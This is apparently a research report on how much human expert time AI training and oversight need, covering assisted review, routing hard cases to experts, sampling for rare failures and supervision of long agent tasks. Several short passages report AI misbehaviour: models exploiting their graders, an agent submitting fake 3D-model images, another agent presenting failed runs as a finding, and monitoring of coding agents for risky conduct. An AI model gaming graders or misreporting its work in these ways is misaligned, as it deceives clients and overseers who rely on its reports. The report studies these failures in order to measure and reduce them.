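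Developers can reduce the time reviewers spend on false alarms by making the assistant more selective. McAleese and colleagues generated several critiques of each answer and chose between them using a score that could favour longer or shorter lists of problems. Shorter lists had fewer invented bugs but missed more real ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. If missing an error would have serious consequences, checking a fairly high number of false alarms may be worth the time.

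Reviewers may also spend the time they save on checking more thoroughly. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 code reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took. Running the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones. The comparison is between human and AI code, not between reviewers with and without AI help, but it suggests that reviewers put more effort into testing when they trust the code less.

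If reviewers used all 36 minutes for further checks, h would stay at 60 minutes and the developer would save nothing. The judgements might be much better, though, since Liu and colleagues got a better reward model from thorough checking than from quick labels. That should suit a developer who is short of good expert judgements, but anyone who mainly wants to spend less would have to limit the time per review.

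### How to measure an assistant's reliability

Before relying on an assistant, a developer needs to know how often it is wrong. Reviewers who have seen its answers can't measure this fairly. Suppose the assistant judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and these reviewers correct 60 of the errors. If the developer treats the reviewers' final judgements as the truth, the other 40 count as correct. The assistant then appears to have made only 60 mistakes, and it would appear to have made none if the reviewers had accepted every answer.

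Some people therefore have to judge a sample of cases without seeing the assistant's output, and others should judge the same cases with its help, to find out whether it makes reviewers better or worse. In the 60-minute example, 1,000 assisted reviews would take 400 hours instead of 1,000. Reviewing 200 of the cases without help as well adds 200 hours, which cuts the saving from 60% to 40%. With 10,000 cases, the same sample would cut it only to 58%, so assistance saves proportionally less time when the dataset is small.

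A developer needs a large sample to justify dropping the checks altogether. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, a developer would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

Unassisted people also make mistakes. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused an agent to fail, using AI summaries only to navigate the agent's trajectory. Two students judging the same trajectory named the same step just 40.3% of the time. If an assistant disagrees with one student, it is hard to know which is wrong.

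One remedy is to combine several independent judgements, as Jain and colleagues did by having three trained raters assess each sentence. Another is to plant errors so that the right answer is known in advance, although planted errors may differ from those a model makes. Developers also have to repeat these measurements as models and reviewers change. Jain and colleagues expect this to become harder, because experts will less often be able to provide a reliable answer to check the assistant against.

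## Whether experts can attend only to the hard cases

Even with an AI assistant, a person has to spend some time on every case they judge. Routing the easy cases to an AI could save much more time because it lowers f, the share of cases that people judge.

### How routing works

Routing usually runs as a loop:

1. An AI model labels every case.
2. A signal, such as the model's confidence, ranks the labels by how likely they are to be wrong.
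3. People check the most doubtful labels and correct them.
4. The developer retrains a model on the corrected data, and the loop starts again.

Step 2 is the weak point. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) points out that people should ideally check the cases the model got wrong, but nobody knows which those are before checking. A common proxy for error is the gap between the probabilities the model gives its two most likely labels. If those are 51% and 49%, a person should probably check the case.

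*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes confidence as the usual signal for choosing which cases people review, and cites earlier work that used it to cut labelling costs by 50 to 96%. Its own method sends people the cases where independent models disagree. Reviewers see two conflicting answers, so they can't simply accept a single suggestion.

Disagreement between people and AI can also expose human mistakes. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for clues to the speaker's attributes, such as being vegetarian. Their labels were mostly right, but for many attributes they missed about half of the examples. An expert later reviewed cases where the annotators and AI disagreed, and found that the AI had caught some examples the annotators missed.

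### Preference data with 6 to 7% of the human labels

The 7% figure comes from *RLTHF* (Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback), by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025). They used two public sets of preference comparisons between short texts, one with 161,000 pairs of chat responses and the other with 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

GPT-4o first chose the better response in every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then calculated how far the reward model agreed with each choice:

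gap = score of the response GPT-4o chose − score of the response it rejected

A large positive gap means GPT-4o's choice fits the pattern the reward model has learned, so it is probably right. A gap near zero means the reward model scored the two responses about equally. If the gap is strongly negative, the choice conflicts with most of GPT-4o's other choices, and the method can reverse it without asking a human. Human labelling starts with the pairs whose gaps are just above this strongly negative range.

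For the next round, the researchers kept the pairs with large gaps and added four copies of each human-labelled pair so that the AI labels wouldn't outweigh the human ones. They left out many of the pairs in between, retrained the reward model and ranked everything again. To reduce human labelling further, they ran the loop on a random quarter of the data and had the final reward model label the rest.

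In the chat data, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. In the summary data, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then trained a small language model on each version of the data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training.

| Source of the preference labels | Chat: comparisons won | Summaries: comparisons won |
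|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by humans | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Humans only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o mislabelled about a quarter of the chat pairs, and people relabelled only 6%, so they can't have corrected most of the errors directly. The reward model must have learned from the corrections and applied them to similar pairs. A few human labels can therefore fix many errors, but only if those errors follow a pattern.

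The experiment doesn't show how much choosing doubtful cases helps by itself. In a version that started from a weaker AI labeller, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on the chat data from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without repeating human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, the same number of targeted human labels raised it only to 75.8%. The random comparison in the table just mixed human labels with GPT-4o's, so human labels on randomly chosen cases might have done much better with the same treatment.

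Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for the study. They used the labels already in the public datasets as the human answers, after changing many of them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. The original labels contained many mistakes, and training on the changed ones gave better results (55.7% against 51.0% for chat). But the changes also made the "human" answers more consistent, and easier for another reward model to learn, than real answers would be. A developer who starts without a full set of human labels can't correct them in this way. Its experts would also be judging the closest pairs, on which people agree least, as Meta found with Llama 2.

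### A few hundred expert labels for judging adverts

Google used real experts in a study of ads that break its rules, such as clickbait. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the process. A language model first labels a large set of ads. The ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled harmless are then separately grouped into clusters of similar ads. Where the two kinds of cluster overlap, experts judge pairs of ads that are very alike but have different labels. Some of the expert labels are used for training and the rest for testing, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

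Even experts disagree about what counts as clickbait, so the study measured agreement instead of accuracy. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because about 95% of the ads in the original training data were harmless. Two people who each labelled 95% of ads harmless at random would agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

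Krause and Chang trained two small Gemini models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, then compared them with versions trained on expert labels. Experts labelled about 400 ads for training and 250 for testing on the easier task, and about 250 for training and 150 for testing on the harder one.

| Task and model | Kappa with 100,000 crowd labels | Kappa with 250–400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
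| Easier task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a great deal with hundreds of times less data, while the smaller one performed about the same. Small datasets for agents also helped most when the starting model was already capable. Neither model came close to the experts, whose agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The "10,000x" in the title refers to Google's larger production models, for which the post gives no scores.

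The expert data differed from the crowd data in several ways. The crowd workers agreed poorly with the experts (0.59 and 0.41), and about 40% of the expert-labelled ads broke the rules, compared with 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. Expert labels on a few hundred randomly chosen ads might have produced part of the gain. Krause and Chang say that, in their experience, labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, so the method depends on careful experts who largely agree.

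### Pausing training to ask an expert

A developer can also choose when to consult an expert, for example once a model in training starts to exploit its grader's errors. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) paused training, collected an expert's written comments on the model's latest work, used them to improve the grader, and resumed training.

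The experiments covered two tasks that a computer can't check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Each model's grader started as a copy of that model. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans.

As an upper limit, Ye and Benton had the expert grade every piece of work during training, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. They then measured how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved:

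gap recovered = (method's score − starting score) / (upper limit − starting score)

| How the grader used expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| In further training | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the stories, recovering the whole gap took a third as many assessments as the upper limit. The written comments were important because a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores became exploitable within 200 training steps after every update.

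These reductions are large, but a tenfold cut from 100,000 assessments still leaves about 10,000. If a human expert took half an hour to read and comment on each research plan, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years full-time. The study doesn't show whether human comments would teach a grader as much, because no human expert took part. It also ran each method only once or twice.

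Knowing when to pause also takes expert time. When Ye and Benton put the feedback into the grader's instructions, they used most of their expert assessments to choose between graders and to check whether the model's work had started to get worse. When they trained the grader further, they updated it at fixed intervals instead.

### Whether doubtful cases teach more than random ones

Ye and Benton also tried showing the expert the work that the grader scored least consistently, or the work where the grader's scores differed most from the expert's. Neither method improved the grader more than random selection did.

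*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for preference comparisons. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons chosen partly because the model was uncertain about them, or on the same number chosen at random. AI judges, including GPT-5, supplied the labels. Targeted selection brought no consistent improvement and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. It did prevent occasional collapses in the general abilities of one weak model, Gemma-2B. If each label took an expert hours, the extra computing time would matter little, but targeted selection would still need to bring some benefit to be worth using.

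By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its method of choosing comparisons produced better reward models than several alternatives. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so a better one might have beaten random choice.

These studies examine which examples a model learns most from. RLTHF instead used selection to find wrong labels in a dataset that was already fully labeled. A doubtful label is more likely to be wrong, so checking it will usually remove more errors than checking a random one, but a model won't necessarily learn more from a doubtful case. The argument for routing hard cases to experts is therefore stronger when an AI can already label most cases correctly than when a developer is deciding which few examples to collect.

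### What the hard cases cost

Xu and colleagues counted labels, not hours. If the cases that go to experts take m times as long as the average case, the human cost is:

share of full human cost = f × m

If experts judge only the hardest 7% of cases, but each takes five times as long as the average case, they cost 35% of what it would cost to have them judge every case. This cuts the cost of labelling by a factor of about three, instead of the 14 expected if all cases took equally long. For 50,000 tasks that average eight hours each, the experts would still work 140,000 hours. The factor of five is an illustration, and good measurements of it are lacking.

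Hard cases may also need more than one opinion. Google had pairs of experts rate its ads, and adding a second expert on every hard case would raise the 35% to 70%. Experts can also charge more per hour. If a developer replaced ordinary annotators at $30 an hour with specialists at $150, judging 7% of the cases would cost 175% of what the annotators would have charged for all of them, even with one specialist per case. The better labels might well be worth the extra money.

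A developer could instead favour doubtful cases that are quick to settle. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking cases by this rule:

review value = (risk of error × ease of correction × harm) / cost of review

A simulation compared ranking answers for review by risk alone with ranking them by review value. It used 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Both rankings filled almost the whole queue with wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct about 43 of the answers in the risk queue and about 102 in the review-value queue. The simulation had no human reviewers, gave every review the same cost, and used a fixed rule to decide which answers could be corrected.

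In one run, the more efficient queue left unreviewed all 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because its rule treated them as hard to fix. Across the runs, it left more harm unreviewed than ranking by risk did, by the study's own weighting. If the failures that matter most are slow to judge, a developer who corrects as many errors as possible per hour will tend to miss them.

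### Errors the AI makes with confidence

Routing sends people the cases where the AI is unsure. If the AI is confident but wrong, the case looks easy and no person sees it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), human annotators were confident about 79 of 100 test cases and unsure about 21. GPT-5.2 made six errors on the unsure cases and three on the clear ones, so sending all 21 unsure cases to experts would have caught two thirds of its errors. These numbers are small, and the annotators' uncertainty was an unrealistically good signal because they had already looked at every case.

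Training on AI labels can make confident errors more common. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, than on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. But the classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident in their mistakes.

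| Source of training labels | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| People | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21–39% |

A developer who sent low-confidence comments to moderators would therefore find a smaller share of the errors. A routing loop also trains mostly on AI labels, so the same thing could happen in each round, although Hakimi and colleagues didn't test this.

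Disagreement between models helps identify hard cases only if the models make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. More capable models will make fewer labelling errors, but comparing their labels may expose a smaller share of the errors that remain.

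How much labeling errors matter depends on whether they are random or share a cause. RLTHF's final reward model still differed from about 8% of the chat labels in the test set, yet the language model trained on its choices did well. Random errors largely cancel out in training. Errors made with high confidence are more likely to share a cause and push the model in one direction, as the few profit-first examples did in the experiment with trading ships.

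### How many reviews can rule out a rare failure

Some failures are so serious that a developer needs to know they almost never happen. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 10,000, a company that runs it a million times will have 100 such incidents. Experts who look only at doubtful cases can't establish how often the failure occurs in the other cases, so somebody has to check a random sample.

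If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So a developer who finds no failures in n reviews can say with 95% confidence that:

failure rate < about 3/n

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, the rule gives an upper limit on the risk. The table applies the rule to AI, with five minutes for a quick judgement and eight hours for a long expert review.

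| Failure rate to rule out | Reviews needed, with no failures found | Hours at five minutes each | Hours at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 240,000 |

One person could do the 30,000 quick reviews in a little over a year. The long reviews would take 120 people a year and cost $36 million at $150 an hour. The developer would also have to repeat at least some of this work after changing the model.

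The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't mean a drug is safe, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the developer needs 60,000 clean reviews instead of 30,000. Critic models might help reviewers notice more failures, but not if the models miss the same ones the reviewers do.

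### What filters and searches miss

People don't have to look for rare failures at random, because an AI filter can read every run and pass on the suspicious ones. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviews the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's own coding agents after each session and sends suspicious cases to people.

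Suppose 10 million runs contain 1,000 failures, and a filter flags 5,000 runs, including 800 of the failures. Reviewers will find a failure in about one in six of the flagged runs. In 5,000 random runs, they would probably find one failure or none. The filter is therefore far better than random review for collecting examples of bad conduct to train against.

Developers can also search for failures, as Lynch and colleagues did when they built scenarios to tempt AI agents into misconduct. Machine learning researchers have a longer tradition of searching for confident mistakes, which they call "unknown unknowns". *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes earlier projects that had people hunt for such mistakes, in one case as a game, and found patterns among them. Its own method starts from known mistakes, uses a language model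 or crowd workers to identify what those mistakes have in common, and generates new examples to cover the blind spot. Finding one failure can therefore lead to many more of the same kind, but it does little to reveal kinds that nobody has thought of.

Neither approach measures how many failures remain. In the example, 200 failures are still among the almost 10 million unflagged runs. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those runs is a failure, people would have to check about 30,000 of them and find none. To show that the rate is as low as 1 in 50,000, the actual rate here, they would need to check about 150,000. A filter makes failures much easier to find, but showing that few are left takes as many checks as it would without one.

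In practice, checks on unflagged cases are often small. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items about which an AI was least confident and confirmed 35. They also reviewed 24 random items from the rest and confirmed them all. With so few items checked, the error rate among the rest could still be as high as about 12%, almost the same as the rate among the doubtful items.

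RLTHF includes a human check of pairs that look easy, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data. For the chat dataset, that is at most about 160 pairs, so even if the check found no errors, about 2% of the easy pairs could still contain them. Xu and colleagues intended the check only to catch a serious misunderstanding of the task, and it is large enough for that.

Hakimi and colleagues used an AI filter to remove about 252,000 comments that seemed unrelated to immigration. To test the filter, they had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the removed comments, and it found no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, the filter could still have removed up to about 1,500 relevant comments, and that limit holds only if GPT-5.2 didn't share the filter's mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that people should check a sample too.

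Developers can make better use of a limited number of human checks by sampling some cases more heavily than others. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) combines AI labels with human labels of cases selected with known probabilities. If a case had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, its correction counts 100 times in the estimate, which removes the bias that AI labels alone would introduce. Every case needs some chance of selection, including those that look safe. The method works well if most errors are in the heavily sampled cases. If most are in cases that look safe, the few that people find will each carry a large weight, and the estimate will vary widely between samples.

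## Why long agentic tasks call for denser supervision

How much a model can learn from each human judgement depends not only on which cases people judge but also on how much work each judgement covers. A person rating a short chat answer can take in the whole answer at once. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it delivers a result, and a single outcome label, such as pass or fail, covers all of them.

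*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, describes supervising individual steps as a central technical problem. As tasks get longer, a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step. If people have to judge the steps, N in the cost identity is the number of steps instead of the number of tasks.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6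 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

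Horizons also seem to be much shorter on everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If agents fail more often on messy work, the people supervising them have more failures to find.

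Reviewing a 27-hour task takes less than 27 hours, since a reviewer only has to read and check the work. But if review takes a constant share of the time a person would need to do the task, review time grows in proportion to task length. If that share is a tenth, a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours to review, and a 270-hour task takes 27 hours.

### How little a pass or fail conveys

The information in a pass/fail label depends on how predictable the result is. If a share p of runs succeed, the average label carries this many bits:

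H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A success-or-failure label carries at most one bit of information on average, which it does when half the runs succeed. If only 1% succeed, it carries about 0.08 bits, because almost every label is a failure that could have been predicted.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 460-step task only 1% of the time.

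The table shows how much information several kinds of feedback provide per unit of time a person spends giving them. The times are illustrative, such as eight hours for a demanding expert review.

| Human feedback | Time | Bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two short answers | 5 minutes | 1 | 12 |
| Pass or fail, when half the runs succeed | 8 hours | 1 | 0.125 |
| Pass or fail, when 1% succeed | 8 hours | 0.08 | 0.01 |
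| Location of the first mistake among 116 steps | 8 hours | 6.9 | 0.86 |
| Scoring guide with 20 yes-or-no items | 8 hours | 20 | 2.5 |
| Demonstration of 1,000 tokens | 8 hours | 1,000 | 125 |

These figures are upper limits, except in the 1% row. They assume equally likely answers and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. An hour of short comparisons can carry 96 times as much information as an hour of pass/fail reviews, and about 1,200 times as much as pass/fail reviews of agents that rarely succeed.

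A scoring guide provides more information than a single pass or fail because it splits one judgement into many, although items that tend to pass or fail together add less. A demonstration gives still more because it specifies every word. If a model gives each token a 50% probability, each token provides one bit. Much of that information concerns wording, which may not matter. A written correction is shorter but can be more relevant, since it can identify the mistake, explain it and give an alternative. This is consistent with Ye and Benton's finding that graders trained only on an expert's scores soon became exploitable.

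An annotator who has spent eight hours on a trajectory knows far more about it than a "fail" label conveys, and recording more of that knowledge may take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, for example, marking specific passages added only 9% to the annotators' time. Denser supervision therefore doesn't have to take proportionally longer, at least when annotators spend most of their time reading.

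Many outcome labels also add no new information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another pass/fail label would have been informative only for the tasks with mixed results.

The same problem arises in training. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at a task and rewards those that beat the group's average. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), for example, uses eight attempts per task. At a 1% success rate, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the outcomes then don't show which attempts were better.

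### Finding the step that went wrong

Even when an outcome label is informative, it applies equally to every action in the run. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the model in this direction:

update = A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | everything before step t)

Here A is how much better or worse the result was than average, and the sum covers every action aₜ. If an agent took 115 good steps and one disastrous one, A is negative and training makes all 116 less likely. Training corrects this over many attempts, because the good steps also appear in successful runs, but it needs more attempts to separate good steps from bad when the task is longer.

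The early experiments on step labels used mathematics, where people can judge each line of a solution. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that outcome labels alone gave about as many correct final answers as step labels on grade-school problems, with less labelling. But cutting the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%, required step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

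*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) collected 800,000 step labels on about 75,000 solutions to competition math problems. Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each test problem, a reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on outcomes. The two training sets differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which a large reward model supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

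The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. For a fully correct solution, step labels add nothing to an outcome label, so the benefit came from knowing where the incorrect solutions went wrong.

At an assumed 30 seconds a step, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours. An agent's steps would probably take longer to judge than lines of mathematics, since one step might change several files or search a database. It can also be unclear whether a step was a mistake, because sensible agents try things that turn out not to work. The students in *LongRCA Bench* disagreed more than half the time about which step caused a failure. Labels on agents' steps may therefore be wrong more often than labels on mathematical steps.

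### Mistakes the demonstrations never reach

Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but mostly about situations that a competent demonstrator gets into. If an agent makes a mistake the demonstrator never made, it has no example of how to recover. For instance, LIMI's trajectories could show recoveries from GPT-5's mistakes, but not from those that GLM-4.5 would make by itself.

A simple model shows how this gets worse with length. An agent makes its first mistake at each step with a small probability ε, and once it has made one, every later step goes wrong too. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly:

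bad steps ≈ εT² / 2

With a per-step error rate ε of 0.1%, an agent that never recovers from a mistake averages about five bad steps in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. An agent that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so they fall somewhere in between.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner adds those corrections to its training data. This fills the gap in the demonstrations, but the expert first has to read what the learner did. Each new version of the learner will also reach new situations, so the cost of human experts recurs, as it did when Meta gathered new comparisons for Llama 2 every week.

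### Why long work is hard to judge

A polished result can hide a serious problem. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and 3D modelling. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes a project in which GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model. A reviewer could tell that the images were fake only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

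The human reviewers compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety also tried AI reviewers calibrated on older models. The AI reviewers ranked the new models roughly correctly but overestimated the acceptance rate almost threefold for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5-fold for Claude Opus 4.8. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible that the difficulty lies in having to open specialised files in the right software and look at them as a client would, which current agents also find difficult.

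Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar experience when it graded models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

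In the next round, a month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The index also measures other skills, so the scores needn't match, but a developer relying on the index would have missed a large difference in the quality of this work.

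The need for human grading can also end. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Few studies have measured how long people take to review a trajectory. The annotators for *Counsel* averaged 20 to 30 minutes just to assess errors that AI judges had flagged. At 30 minutes each, pass/fail labels provide up to two bits an hour, a sixth of the rate for five-minute comparisons. The table shows a much larger gap, a factor of 96, because it assumes eight hours per review. That assumption fits work that a reviewer must partly redo to check, and nobody seems to have measured how common such work is.

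### Tests and AI labellers instead of people

The low rate of bits per hour matters only when a person has to spend that time reviewing. When a computer can check the result, a developer can collect a million outcome labels without human review. Even at a 1% success rate, those labels carry about 80,000 bits in total.

This is a strong reply for coding and mathematics, where automatic checks have made reinforcement learning very effective. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the method is much harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. In METR's latest tests of this kind of work, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

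Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons were chosen to suit automatic scoring, so rapid progress on them is weak evidence of progress on work that needs a human judge. METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole.

Another AI model might be able to score the steps when a test can't. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, a fixed AI teacher scores the agent's actions, and training adds these scores, at half weight, to the outcome signal. Eight attempts of 100 steps each could then provide 800 step scores as well as eight outcome labels, with no human labelling. Even if all eight attempts fail, the agent can still learn which actions the teacher preferred.

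More supervision from a teacher isn't always better. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) found that two methods that never fully withdrew the teacher's influence did worse than reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, because they held the agent to the teacher's level. Withdrawing the teacher too early left the agent with too few rewards to learn from. The best results came from reducing the teacher's influence as the agent caught up, then removing it completely. A laboratory training the most capable model in a field has no better model to act as teacher, so it may reach this limit sooner.

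In *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026), a small model learned household tasks in a text simulation from a larger teacher model's feedback on its own attempts. Its success rate in familiar rooms rose from 12.9% to 40.4%, which closed less than half the gap to the teacher's 71.4%. A variant with more guidance reached only 22.3%. The study's own method focuses on the tokens where the two models disagree, about a quarter of the total.

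AI labels also depend on the AI's judgement. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would carry over into their labels. But a flawed judge can still be useful. In the latest Remote Labor Index tests, a separate critic agent inspected each result and sent it back for improvement. It only had to find something worth fixing, which is easier than estimating how often clients would accept the work. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety credits this review loop with turning larger budgets into better work, though no comparison isolated the critic's effect.

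### Supervising only a few steps

Developers can also supervise closely in a few places and leave the rest of the trajectory alone. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a version of DAgger in which a stronger AI model, the teacher, takes over briefly from a weaker one, the student:

1. The student learns from the teacher's full demonstrations.
2. The student attempts each training task by itself.
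3. The researchers pick a random point in the attempt, and the teacher continues from there for a few steps.
4. They retrain the original model on the demonstrations and the teacher's new steps.

The student model's own steps serve only as context, so it doesn't learn to imitate its earlier mistakes. The researchers counted everything the teacher produced, including work they later discarded, which gives a fairer measure of cost than the size of the final dataset.

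The table compares the new method with the best model trained only on full demonstrations, using three tests. HotpotQA contains questions that need several searches to answer, TB-Dev has 70 command-line tasks, and ALFWorld is the household simulation also used in *Dense Is Not Enough*.

| Test | Steps per takeover | Change in accuracy | Change in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Up to 2 | +0.5 points | −20% |
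| TB-Dev | Up to 3 | +5.4 points | −83% |
| ALFWorld | Until the task ended | +1.1 points | −5% |

The saving on TB-Dev is impressive, but with only 70 tasks, the true gain in accuracy could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.4 points. The gain on ALFWorld could be due to chance. Stopping the teacher after five steps on ALFWorld used 22% fewer tokens than letting it finish. The score was 1.8 points lower, which could also be due to chance.

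A single step from the teacher was often not enough, perhaps because one step is too short to show a recovery. On TB-Dev, three steps scored 7.8 points higher than one and cost only 11% more. The added cost was small because the teacher has to process the whole history before it can take even one step.

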